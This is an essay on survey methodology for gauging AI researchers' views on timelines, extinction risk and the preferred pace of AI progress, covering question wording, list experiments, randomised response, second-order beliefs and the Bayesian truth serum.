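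A respondent in the fixed-years group might give a 10% chance for ten years, 30% for twenty and 60% for forty. She has not named a year for a 50% chance, so the investigators fit a smooth curve to her three answers, average the curves of all respondents and find the year when the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting and combining the curves require judgement. The published estimate of 2047 therefore depends on the analysts' choices as well as the respondents' answers.

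The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so comparing one format in one year with the other format in the next would be meaningless. But AI Impacts used both formats in both years, so the gap does not explain the movement. Even the more distant 2023 forecast, at 34 years, was nearer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37.

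An even larger gap appeared when the team asked some people about tasks and others about occupations. The forecast probability reached 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every task, but only in 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three surveys that asked both questions (2016, 2022 and 2023).

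Grace and colleagues do not know why the two versions of the question produced different answers. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have made full automation seem more remote. Another possible explanation is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have excluded physical work from "tasks" but not from "occupations". Because the two versions differed in several ways at once, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

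Some changes of wording do not affect the answers. When the team asked how much society should prioritise research on AI safety, it showed half of the respondents an extra example about biased AI systems. The example made no difference, and 70% wanted such research to have a higher priority.

The most extreme result comes from members of the public. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction. Those who answered in per cent gave a median of 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Their median was about 750,000 times smaller, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), or roughly 1 in 15 million. The new version changed both the format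 and the examples, so it is unclear which change caused the difference.

Katja Grace doubts that AI researchers are so easily moved. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who really believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. These are good reasons to think that researchers did not simply mistype a tiny number. But the rounding argument depends on people having a number in mind before they see the question, and many members of the public in the experiment didn't seem to have one. Repeating the experiment with AI researchers would be a better way to settle the matter.

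The institute asked a newer panel of experts to divide probability among three scenarios for AI in 2030. On average, they gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress. In the same 2025 critique, the critic objects that even the slow scenario describes a useful assistant, so sceptics have no lower option to choose. Other questions in the survey did allow very low expectations, which limits how far the missing option could have misled readers. A question about preferred speed can have the same fault if its slowest option is still faster than some respondents would like. For example, if the slowest option is "much slower", people who want development to stop have no separate answer to choose.

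None of these experiments tested questions about preferred speed, and all but the one that added an example about bias tested forecasts. Grace and colleagues and O'Donovan and colleagues each describe only one wording of their question about preferred speed. Preferences may change less with wording than guesses about the year 2047 do, because people need no arithmetic to form them, but the evidence for that is weak, since it comes from one added example that did not change opinions on safety research.

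### Half of researchers in one survey, 3% in another

Surveys seem to disagree most about extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the London survey, 3.4% of those who gave their single biggest worry about AI named existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

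The range in the AI Impacts survey comes partly from wording. Each respondent saw one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". When the question set no time limit, 47% gave at least a 10% chance. The figure was 41% when the outcome had to happen within 100 years, and 51% when it had to result from people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the last figure should be no higher than the first. The four-point difference could be chance, but it pushed the share of people answering 10% or more past half, which doubled the published median from 5% to 10%.

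The lowest figure, 38%, comes from a question in a different format. Respondents assumed that machines able to do every task would exist, and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On average they gave the worst outcome 9%. For a question about extinction or disempowerment alone, with no time limit, the average was 16.2%. People apparently gave less to the worst outcome when they had to leave room for four others.

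None of this explains a gap as large as the one between 38% and 3.4%. The main reason is that the London team asked people to name only one worry. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance may well name fake news instead if she is nearly certain that AI will flood elections with it, and both answers would be honest.

The London team's questions about misinformation show how much the format matters. When respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, as Tech Brew reports. When the same people wrote down their one greatest worry, 8.8% of the answers mentioned misinformation. The lower figure doesn't mean that researchers don't care about it.

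The sorting of answers also kept the figure for existential risk low. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says that she and her colleagues sorted the answers by hand, and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. They used 51 categories, and the largest, malicious use, had only 10.6% of the answers. Alignment and control, which covers keeping AI in line with human values, had 4.0%, advanced AI had 2.0% and disempowerment 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these three categories account for at most 10.4% of the answers, since one answer could fall into several categories. One respondent wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety". The team filed this under unspecified fears about safety, but another reader could have counted it as existential risk.

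Karanam notes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". The title of her article nevertheless asks whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not". The survey question doesn't support that answer, because it shows only that few researchers put this threat first. The London team would have had to ask directly how many of the others also take it seriously.

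The two surveys had largely similar results where their questions were similar. In both, researchers worried most widely about harms that were already visible. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven possible harms, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other harm.

The 2025 interviews by Field and colleagues show how a narrower subject affects the answers. Most of the researchers named automating AI research among the worst risks, but they had agreed to an interview on that subject and were allowed to name several risks.

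Only 1.6% of the answers in the London survey (about 60 people) expressed worry about speed, and 1.0% (about 37 people) expressed worry that progress might stall or pause. The speed category was defined as worry about the "rapid development of increasingly large models", so it combines pace with scale. Someone who fears that progress will stall may be forecasting the technology's limits without wanting it to go faster.

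These small shares are compatible with the finding that four in ten rejected maximum speed when the team asked them about it. Together, the results suggest that in mid-2024 most researchers had an opinion on pace when asked, but did not see it as the main problem. Some who named job losses or misuse may also have thought that slower progress would help, without saying so.

### Should anyone ask researchers for probabilities?

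O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts asked the wrong kind of question when it asked researchers for the probability of extinction, because the question treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, which they lack. They say it "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty among AI researchers" and leaves researchers no room to describe the risks in their own terms. Karanam likewise says that researchers' views are valuable as evidence of the concerns of people close to the technology, not as predictions.

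Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, and her own experiments on wording are some of the best evidence for that. She gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people had often assumed that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and even rough guesses were enough to prove them wrong. Second, governments have to guess, because any decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on its benefits and harms. Grace prefers the guesses of many informed people to the unstated guesses of a few officials.

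Her first reason is the stronger one for measuring attitudes, because it holds as long as the answers are sincere, even if they are inaccurate. The London team is right that a median of 5% hides disagreement, but the full set of answers shows much of it. In the AI Impacts survey, 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so most respondents were unsure themselves as well as divided from one another. The London team's own question about whether AGI is inevitable also calls for a prediction, and respondents can't use it to express a 60% chance. The team's open question is worded as if people are worried, and only 1.4% replied that nothing worried them.

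Probabilities are least useful when compared across surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted one of the AI Impacts questions for an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The study attributes the difference partly to the kind of people who attend such an event, but it also added a qualification to the question, had people choose from ranges instead of writing a number, and took place more than two years later. With so many differences, we can learn almost nothing from the comparison about how the public's opinions differ from researchers'.

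### A set of questions that keeps the attitudes apart

A survey could test the claim that researchers favour scale and speed by asking only a few more questions than existing surveys do. The questions below would record each of Ines's views separately.

| Question | What it records | How Ines would answer |
|---|---|---|
| What, if anything, most pleases or worries you about the way AI is developing? | What comes to mind unprompted | Nobody is ready for it |
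| In how many years will there be a 50% chance that AI can do most of your present job? | Forecast | Three or fewer |
| If developers enlarged today's systems but invented no new training methods, how likely is it that AI could do most of your present job within ten years? | Technical belief about scaling | Unlikely |
| Should a larger, equal or smaller share of AI research money go into enlarging models? | Evaluation of scaling | Larger |
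| If all developers had to change speed together, which speed would you prefer for the next five years? | Speed preference with coordination | Much slower |
| If one leading laboratory could change its speed while its rivals carried on as now, which speed should it choose? | Speed preference without coordination | The current speed |
| Would you support or oppose a treaty that made all leading developers slow down? | Policy view | Support |

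Ines's answer about research money is consistent with her wish for slow progress. She thinks that larger models alone won't be able to replace her, and that money spent on them can't pay for the new training method that would. Someone who wants slow progress can therefore favour scaling, and someone in a hurry can oppose it as a waste of time.

The open question has to come first, so that the other questions don't influence its answers. Every respondent should get all seven questions, so that investigators can see which views people tend to hold together. The two questions about speed should offer "stop" as well as the usual five options, describe the current speed by what AI systems achieved over the past year, and appear in random order. To test for acquiescence, investigators could give half the sample the treaty question as a choice between two opposing statements.

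A random part of the sample should also get the 2023 question on speed in its original words, because answers can only show whether opinion has moved if the wording is identical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists two forecasts among its best evidence that AI progress is accelerating. In August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The second number is far higher, but it is one person's answer to a different question.

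## Asking about opinions that people may not state openly

A clear question put to the right people still fails if they hide their real answer. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987 and built a theory around it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He defines it there as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*).

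If Ines, who wants much slower progress, tells a reporter that the current pace is about right, she is falsifying her preference. If she declines the interview, she is only keeping quiet. If she says she opposes a pause by her own employer, she is doing neither, because she does oppose it.

In Kuran's account, people weigh the discomfort of pretending against the damage that honesty would do to their reputation, which depends on how many others already say the same thing. Suppose ten colleagues all want slower progress. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on, until all ten have spoken. If the second colleague instead waits for two others, only the first ever speaks, although all ten still want slower progress. A sudden wave of signatures on a letter from laboratory employees may therefore reflect only a small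 change in willingness to sign, and earlier silence is poor evidence that the employees were content.

### Reasons to misreport, in both directions

People in AI might misreport their views on speed for several reasons. A lab employee may own shares that gain value if the company grows quickly, or feel loyal to colleagues who are working hard on the next model. Either could lead her to overstate her support for speed. If she has signed a confidentiality agreement and interprets it broadly, she will more likely decline to answer, which adds to nonresponse bias. An official may repeat the party line on the race with China.

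People can also have reasons to sound more cautious than they are. A researcher whose grant comes from a funder worried about catastrophe has a reason to sound cautious. Many people also want to seem responsible, and "slower" sounds more responsible than "faster". Even in laboratories, an employee who wants to hurry may keep quiet if the chief executive has called for restraint.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people misreport on a sensitive topic only when four conditions hold. The respondent must have some person or organisation in mind, think it could find out or guess her answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect bad consequences from giving a different one. An employee who gets a questionnaire at her work address may think all four conditions hold for her employer. If she gets it at home from a university she trusts,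 she may think her employer couldn't find out or guess her answer, and then she has no reason to hide it from her employer.

When two groups misreport their opinions in opposite directions, the errors can cancel out in the overall figure but still distort a comparison between the groups. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 laboratory employees and 1,000 academics, and 35% of each group wants slower progress. If only 25% of the employees say so while 45% of the academics do, the overall figure is still 35%, but the survey shows a 20-point gap between the groups when there is none.

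### List experiments

Survey researchers have several ways to let people answer without revealing their own opinion. In a list experiment, they randomly split the sample in half. One half sees $J$ harmless statements, and the other sees the same statements plus the sensitive one, for a total of $J+1$. Each person reports only how many statements they accept.

For AI researchers, the four harmless statements might be that conferences accept too many papers, that reviewers are usually careful, that laboratories should publish more of their code, and that laboratories should keep more of their code private. The fifth, sensitive statement would be "AI progress should be slower than it is now". If people shown four statements agree with 1.90 on average and people shown all five agree with 2.25, the extra 0.35 must come from the fifth statement, so about 35% want slower progress, though nobody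 has individually said so.

This reasoning needs two assumptions. The fifth statement must not change how people judge the other four, and people must count honestly.

The main cost is precision. The standard error of an estimate is about half its 95% margin of error. With 1,000 people in each group and a variance of about 1 in their counts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1000}+\frac{1}{1000}} \approx 0.045,$$

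or 4.5 percentage points. Asking all 2,000 people directly, when 35% agree, gives a standard error of about 1.1 points. Only half of the sample sees the sensitive statement in a list experiment, and the other statements add noise to their answers. Using typical values from past studies, Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

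A survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election illustrates the method. The counts imply that about 20% had received money from a party or politician, and that about 23% had voted for someone because of such money. The second figure can't really be larger than the first, but each estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so chance easily explains the difference. When asked directly, about as many people said they had received money as the counts implied, but clearly fewer said it had influenced their vote. Voters were apparently willing to admit taking money but less willing to admit that it had swayed them.

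Noise on this scale is a serious problem for small populations. If the 675 people who answered the AI Impacts question on preferred speed had taken part in a list experiment instead, an estimate of 35% would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Even if all 535 members of the US Congress took part in one, the margin would be about 17 points, whereas a direct question answered by all of them would have no sampling error.

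Some answers also reveal the respondent's view of the sensitive statement. An employee who accepts all five statements has to answer "five", which shows that she wants slower progress. If she says "four" to protect herself, the estimate will be too low. When the embarrassing position is to reject the sensitive statement, an answer of zero causes the same problem. Investigators make this less likely by including statements that few people accept together, such as the two about publishing code and keeping it private.

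A double list experiment can halve the variance. Everyone gets two different lists, one of which, chosen at random, contains the sensitive statement. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used this design in July 2026 to ask paid survey-takers whether they had ever completed a study with the help of an AI tool. They assigned 1,996 people to the lists and asked another 504 directly.

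### Randomised response

Randomised response uses chance to hide whether any one answer is truthful. In one version, the respondent rolls a die that the investigator can't see. She must say "yes" if it shows 1, say "no" if it shows 6, and answer truthfully otherwise. *Individual Deniability, Statistical Honesty* describes a survey that used this rule to ask farmers a sensitive question about leopards.

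Suppose that 40% of AI researchers say "yes" when asked under this rule whether they want slower progress. One-sixth of all respondents had to say "yes" because of the die, and two-thirds answered truthfully. The share who really want slower progress is therefore

$$\frac{0.40-1/6}{2/3}=0.35.$$

*A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework* (2019) gives the general rule, which is to subtract the chance of a forced "yes" from the observed share of "yes" answers and divide the result by the chance of a truthful answer. This works with coins, spinners or anything else with known odds.

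With 2,000 people, the standard error is about 1.6 points, compared with 4.5 for the list experiment. But the die hides people's views less well than it seems to. If 35% want slower progress, someone who says "yes" has a 73% chance of being one of them, compared with 10% for someone who says "no". A coin that forces "yes" on heads better protects people who say "yes", but its standard error is larger.

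| Method, with 2,000 people of whom 35% want slower progress | Standard error | What an answer reveals about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.1 points | Everything, if she is honest |
| Die: 1 forces "yes", 6 forces "no" | 1.6 points | "Yes" means a 73% chance that she wants slower progress |
| Coin: heads forces "yes" | 2.1 points | "Yes" means a 52% chance; "no" means she doesn't |
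| Double list experiment | About 3.2 points | Usually little, except at the top or bottom of a list |
| Single list experiment | 4.5 points | Usually little, except at the top or bottom of the list |

AI researchers can work out the 73% for themselves, and may then trust the method less. Understanding a procedure doesn't guarantee trust in it. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people misreport in surveys, describes experiments with several versions of randomised response. Over 79% of participants said they had completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them fully anonymous.

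People who distrust the method may say "no" whatever the die shows. If one in ten did so in the example, the share of "yes" answers would fall from 40% to 36%, and the estimate from 35% to 29%. If enough people did so, fewer than one-sixth would say "yes" and the estimate would be negative.

Ibbett, Dorward and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental validation of specialized questioning techniques in conservation*, tested how well people follow such rules. They asked 609 people living near protected areas in Indonesia and Tanzania to answer on behalf of invented characters, some of whom hunted wildlife. One test used a die with the same odds as in the example above. People refused indirect questions more often than direct ones and found them harder to understand. Even so, when the character hunted, most of the indirect methods, including randomised response, produced more correct answers than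 direct questions did. But depending on the method, between 59% and 89% of people said they would feel uncomfortable using it to report their own hunting. AI researchers would presumably find the instructions easier to follow, though they might be just as uneasy about the purpose.

### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments in 264 cases from about thirty years of research. Direct questions gave figures about 4 points lower on average than list experiments where the original investigators had expected people to hide something, and about 12 points higher where they had expected people to exaggerate. The differences varied widely by topic. People overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points and understated vote buying by about 8, but showed little sign of concealing racial or religious prejudice.

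These averages are reassuring about the surveys of AI researchers. In the October 2023 AI Impacts survey, 34.7% of respondents said they wanted slower progress and 38.4% said they wanted faster progress. For either group to be a majority, the survey would have had to understate the first share by more than 15 points or the second by nearly 12. Errors that large are possible, but they are much larger than the 4 points typical of topics on which investigators expect concealment.

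This evidence is limited because none of the 264 comparisons concerned opinions about AI among people who build it. List experiments are also an imperfect standard, so both methods can be wrong even when their results are close.

Some people seem to have hidden how they voted in Mississippi, where voters rejected an anti-abortion amendment in 2011. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro telephoned people listed in public records as having voted and compared their answers with the official result. In the 19 counties studied, 65.3% had voted "no". Asked directly, only 30% of respondents said they had voted "no", or 40% of those who said either "yes" or "no". The unweighted estimates were 44% from the list experiment and 63% from the randomised response question.

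Anyone comparing only the direct question with the list experiment would have estimated a bias of about 4 points, but the real error was about 25. One possible reason is that the list asked whether people had voted "yes", so the roughly 10% who answered zero revealed that they had voted "no". The list estimate also had a standard error of about 6 points, too small to explain the whole shortfall.

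Mississippi is probably close to a worst case for concealment, because the investigators chose counties where they expected it and respondents had to tell a stranger on the telephone how they had voted. AI researchers have usually filled in online questionnaires alone. Bursztyn and colleagues report a Norwegian experiment in which 4.2% of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online.

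The same review is less favourable to the indirect methods. It found only two studies that checked list experiments against records for each respondent, and in both the list experiment was less accurate than a direct question. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, the false positive rate was about 18% with the list and 5% with a direct question. In the other, on voter turnout, people seem to have given a plausible number without really working through the list. Randomised response also did badly in many of the studies that checked it. But direct questions can fail badly too. In the Ugandan study, 85% of the firms that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly.

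### Choosing a method for AI researchers

A list experiment reduces bias but adds noise, so it is worth using only if the bias it removes is large enough. According to the *Errata* to the paper by Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 1,000 people is likely to come closer to the truth than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Showing that people are hiding something is harder, because a study of 1,000 people would need a bias of more than 16 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

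A search of arXiv found no list experiment on AI researchers. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies the technique to AI models instead. List experiments need large samples, but this hardly matters with models because investigators can repeat the same question thousands of times.

In a survey of a few hundred laboratory employees, asking directly and protecting respondents' privacy is probably better than asking indirectly. Investigators can write to private addresses and avoid collecting details that would identify anyone. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans. At a laboratory, job title and years of service might be enough. Prominent promises of anonymity can backfire by alerting people that a question is sensitive. Investigators can also score people's answers by comparing them with those people's predictions of how others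 will answer. Privacy precautions, scoring, randomized response and list experiments will not help much with someone who wants to see herself as responsible.

Investigators could also measure the gap between public and private answers directly by asking everyone the same question about preferred speed, but telling a random half beforehand that the investigators will publish their answers with their names. With 1,000 people in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points, so investigators would probably detect a gap of 6 points. People who don't want their names on their answers may drop out, so the investigators would have to report how many left each half.

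## What researchers think other researchers believe

When people keep their opinions to themselves, their colleagues have to guess them. Investigators can measure how accurate the guesses are by asking everyone whether they think AI progress should be slower, for instance, and what share of respondents they expect to say that it should. That estimate is a second-order belief, a belief about what other members of a group believe.

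In 2009, the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers about disputed questions in the field and ran a separate "metasurvey" in which philosophers predicted the results. They had noticed that papers often make sweeping claims about what philosophers think. In a passage that Michael and colleagues quote, Bourget and Chalmers suggest that the received wisdom in a field may rest on "what most people think most people think", regardless of what most people actually think.

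### The 2022 survey of language researchers

Michael and colleagues modeled their survey on the philosophers' surveys. In May and June 2022 they asked NLP researchers whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with each of 32 statements. There was no neutral option, but respondents who couldn't take a side could say that they knew too little, call the question ill-posed or decline to answer. The published percentages exclude these responses.

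After each group of statements, respondents predicted what share of people would agree at least weakly. They chose from five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%. To average the predictions, the team used the midpoint of each band, so the lowest band counted as 10%.

The team aimed to survey people who had published at least two papers in the previous three years in venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. Publication records showed 6,323 such people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this condition, about 5% of the target population.

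These 327 respondents were not a random sample. The team advertised on Twitter, on the ACL's mailing list, in Slack channels and at a conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to 568 prolific authors. It promised to give $10 to charity for each respondent. More respondents said they heard about the survey on Twitter (37%) than anywhere else. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while China accounted for 3% of respondents and 9% of members. Academics made up 73% of the sample and people in industry 22%.

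The statement about scaling was that scaling up established techniques, with all the computing power and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. The gap between actual and predicted opinion was larger for this statement than for any other.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up established techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
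| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests of performance) | 88% | 65% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| Better data and more accurate models could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 51% | 49% |

Respondents overestimated how keen their colleagues were on scale and benchmarks, and underestimated their interest in linguistics and other sciences. They made a similar mistake when asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, chosen by a third of respondents, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Only 12% had predicted this, and respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to come first.

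Respondents who were more confident in their predictions of what the field thinks were not more accurate. The 5% who were completely confident were off by 20.9 percentage points on average. Those who were only slightly confident were the most accurate group, off by 18.5 points, though the difference between the two groups is small.

### Why the predictions were wrong

Treating each predicted band as its midpoint changes any one prediction by at most 10 points, so the average exact prediction for the scaling claim was at least 37%, still 20 points too high. The gap between predicted and actual agreement that the field focuses too much on scale is less certain, because the exact average prediction could have been as high as 68%, close to the true 72%.

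People who have no idea what others think tend to guess near the middle. Michael and colleagues point out that this would make unpopular views look more popular than they are, and popular views less so. Most of the errors in the table fit this pattern, but two don't. About half of respondents agreed that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half agreed that it would require strong assumptions built into a system by experts. The average predictions were between 31% and 39%. Guessing near the middle can't explain these errors, because a guess of 50% would have been about right. Respondents overestimated how much their colleagues trust general methods and scale.

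The false consensus effect should have worked against this. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people with the opposite view do. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing an advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused guessed that most other students would make the same choice they had.

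The effect is partly reasonable, because one's own opinion is evidence about the group. Suppose a researcher knows nothing about her colleagues' views and considers every share who might agree with a statement, from 0% to 100%, equally likely. If she agrees with it herself, she has seen one case of agreement, and by the laws of probability, her best estimate of the share is two-thirds, which falls in the NLP survey's 60–80% band. If she disagrees, her best estimate is one-third, in the 20–40% band.

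If all respondents had reasoned like this, the average predictions would have been

$$0.17 \times 70 + 0.83 \times 30 \approx 37\%$$

for the scaling claim, and $0.72 \times 70 + 0.28 \times 30 \approx 59\%$ for the claim that the field focuses too much on scale. The real averages were 47% and 58%. So the error about the field's focus on scale is almost exactly what we would expect from people who know nothing about their colleagues and generalise from themselves. The error about what scaling can do is ten points larger than that. Even if every supporter of the scaling claim ticked the highest band, the sceptics' predictions must have averaged at least 38%. Many of them apparently thought their colleagues were unlike them.

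Respondents may have been right that their colleagues held different views, if the survey missed many of the people who believe in scaling. It had too few people from industry, whose views differed from those of academics on some questions. For example, 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry thought that private firms had too much influence. If industry were 24 points more favourable to scaling as well, and made up half the field instead of 22%, support for the scaling claim would rise by about 7 points, to 24%. For the predicted 47% to be correct for the whole field, about 49% of the people who didn't take part would have to agree with the claim, nearly three times the share among those who did. The same correction for industry would lower the share who see too much focus on scale from 72% to 65%, which would halve the gap between that result and the prediction.

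The extreme wording of the scaling claim is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. Michael and colleagues argue that odd wording affects opinions and predictions equally, so comparing the two is still fair. This is true if people read the statement the same way both times, but a respondent might weigh every word when giving her own view and then predict how enthusiastic her colleagues are about scaling in general. The milder statement about the field's focus had a gap of 14 points instead of 30, which fits this explanation, although that statement is also about something different.

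Researchers in 2022 probably overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling, but by less than the widely cited 30 points. This was at most mild pluralistic ignorance, because the average predictions put both majorities on the correct side of 50%. Twitter may have misled respondents, 76% of whom followed or posted about the field there. They may also have drawn the wrong conclusion from what companies were building and conferences were accepting.

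These numbers are from the spring of 2022. Researchers' opinions and their predictions of each other's opinions may both have changed since then, and not necessarily together. If more researchers now believe in scaling, for example, the old prediction of 47% could be right today even if no one has become better at guessing. The survey also had no question about how fast AI should advance, so it doesn't show whether researchers misjudge one another's views on speed.

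### Using predictions to reward honesty

Investigators can pay people for accurate forecasts, but they have no obvious way to pay for honest opinions, since they can't check them. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method that he called the Bayesian truth serum. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. For answer $k$, the score is

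$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k},$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. People also earn a separate score for predicting accurately.

This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do, which is the pattern behind the false consensus effect. They should therefore also expect it to be more common than the average prediction.

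Suppose everyone at Ines's laboratory starts out believing that either 60% or 20% of the staff want slower progress, and that the two cases are equally likely. Ines wants slower progress herself. A member of staff is three times as likely to want this in the 60% case, so she now gives that case a probability of 75%. Her prediction is $0.75 \times 60 + 0.25 \times 20 = 50\%$. Colleagues who don't want slower progress reason the same way from their own opinion and predict 33%. If everyone else answers honestly, Ines can expect these scores:

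| Ines's answer | Score if 60% want slower progress | Score if 20% do | Average, given her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slower" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 |
| "Not slower" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 |

She does better by telling the truth. A colleague who doesn't want slower progress also does better by telling the truth: he or she can expect +0.05 for saying so and −0.28 for claiming to want it.

The result depends on having many respondents who start with the same beliefs about the group. Those who share an opinion must also draw the same conclusion about the group from it. Each respondent must expect the others to answer honestly, and must care more about the score than about any drawback of being honest.

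Prelec designed the method for subjective questions, but its assumptions are doubtful for AI researchers' views on speed. Ines has talked to her colleagues for years, so her own opinion adds little to what she knows about theirs. Two people who want slower progress, one because of job losses and the other because of the risk of catastrophe, may have very different ideas of how many people agree with them. If Ines expects her colleagues to hide their wish for slower progress, she should also expect "slower" to be a rare answer, and answering honestly may lose her points. A few dollars also won't persuade someone to answer honestly if she thinks her employer might see her answer.

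Prelec and two colleagues later used the same two questions to find correct answers. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 35% say that it isn't, while the average predictions are 75% and 25%. "No" is more common than predicted, so the rule picks it over the majority's answer, and it is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect many others to get it wrong, whereas people who think the capital is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

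In the NLP survey, 83% rejected the scaling claim, compared with a predicted 53%. The rule therefore favours the sceptics' answer, but this is weak evidence about language models. The rule works when the people who are right also recognise the mistake others are making. If the sceptics of 2022 had overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm because of Twitter, their answer would be surprisingly popular whether or not it was correct.

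The rule is even less useful for preferences. The view that the field focuses too much on scale was also surprisingly popular, since 72% held it and their colleagues had predicted only 58%. That gap shows that researchers underestimated support for the view, but it can't show what the field ought to value.

Investigators sometimes ask respondents what other people think as a polite way to learn what respondents think themselves. This can mislead. In the NLP survey, using respondents' predictions to estimate support for the scaling claim would have produced an error of 30 points.

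### A panel that predicts its own vote

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for three years. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can tell whether individuals have changed their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. The 339 experts who took part included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

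Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The institute invited prominent people whom a policymaker might consult, so the panel doesn't represent all AI researchers. Staff of the top AI laboratories were 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, were 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed.

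Most of the panel's questions are forecasts that will eventually be checked against what happens. In 2025, for instance, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040.

People may still disagree in 2030 about whether AI progress was "rapid", so the institute decided to settle that question by a vote of the panel. It described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best human minds. It then asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

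When the institute published these results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the experts had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

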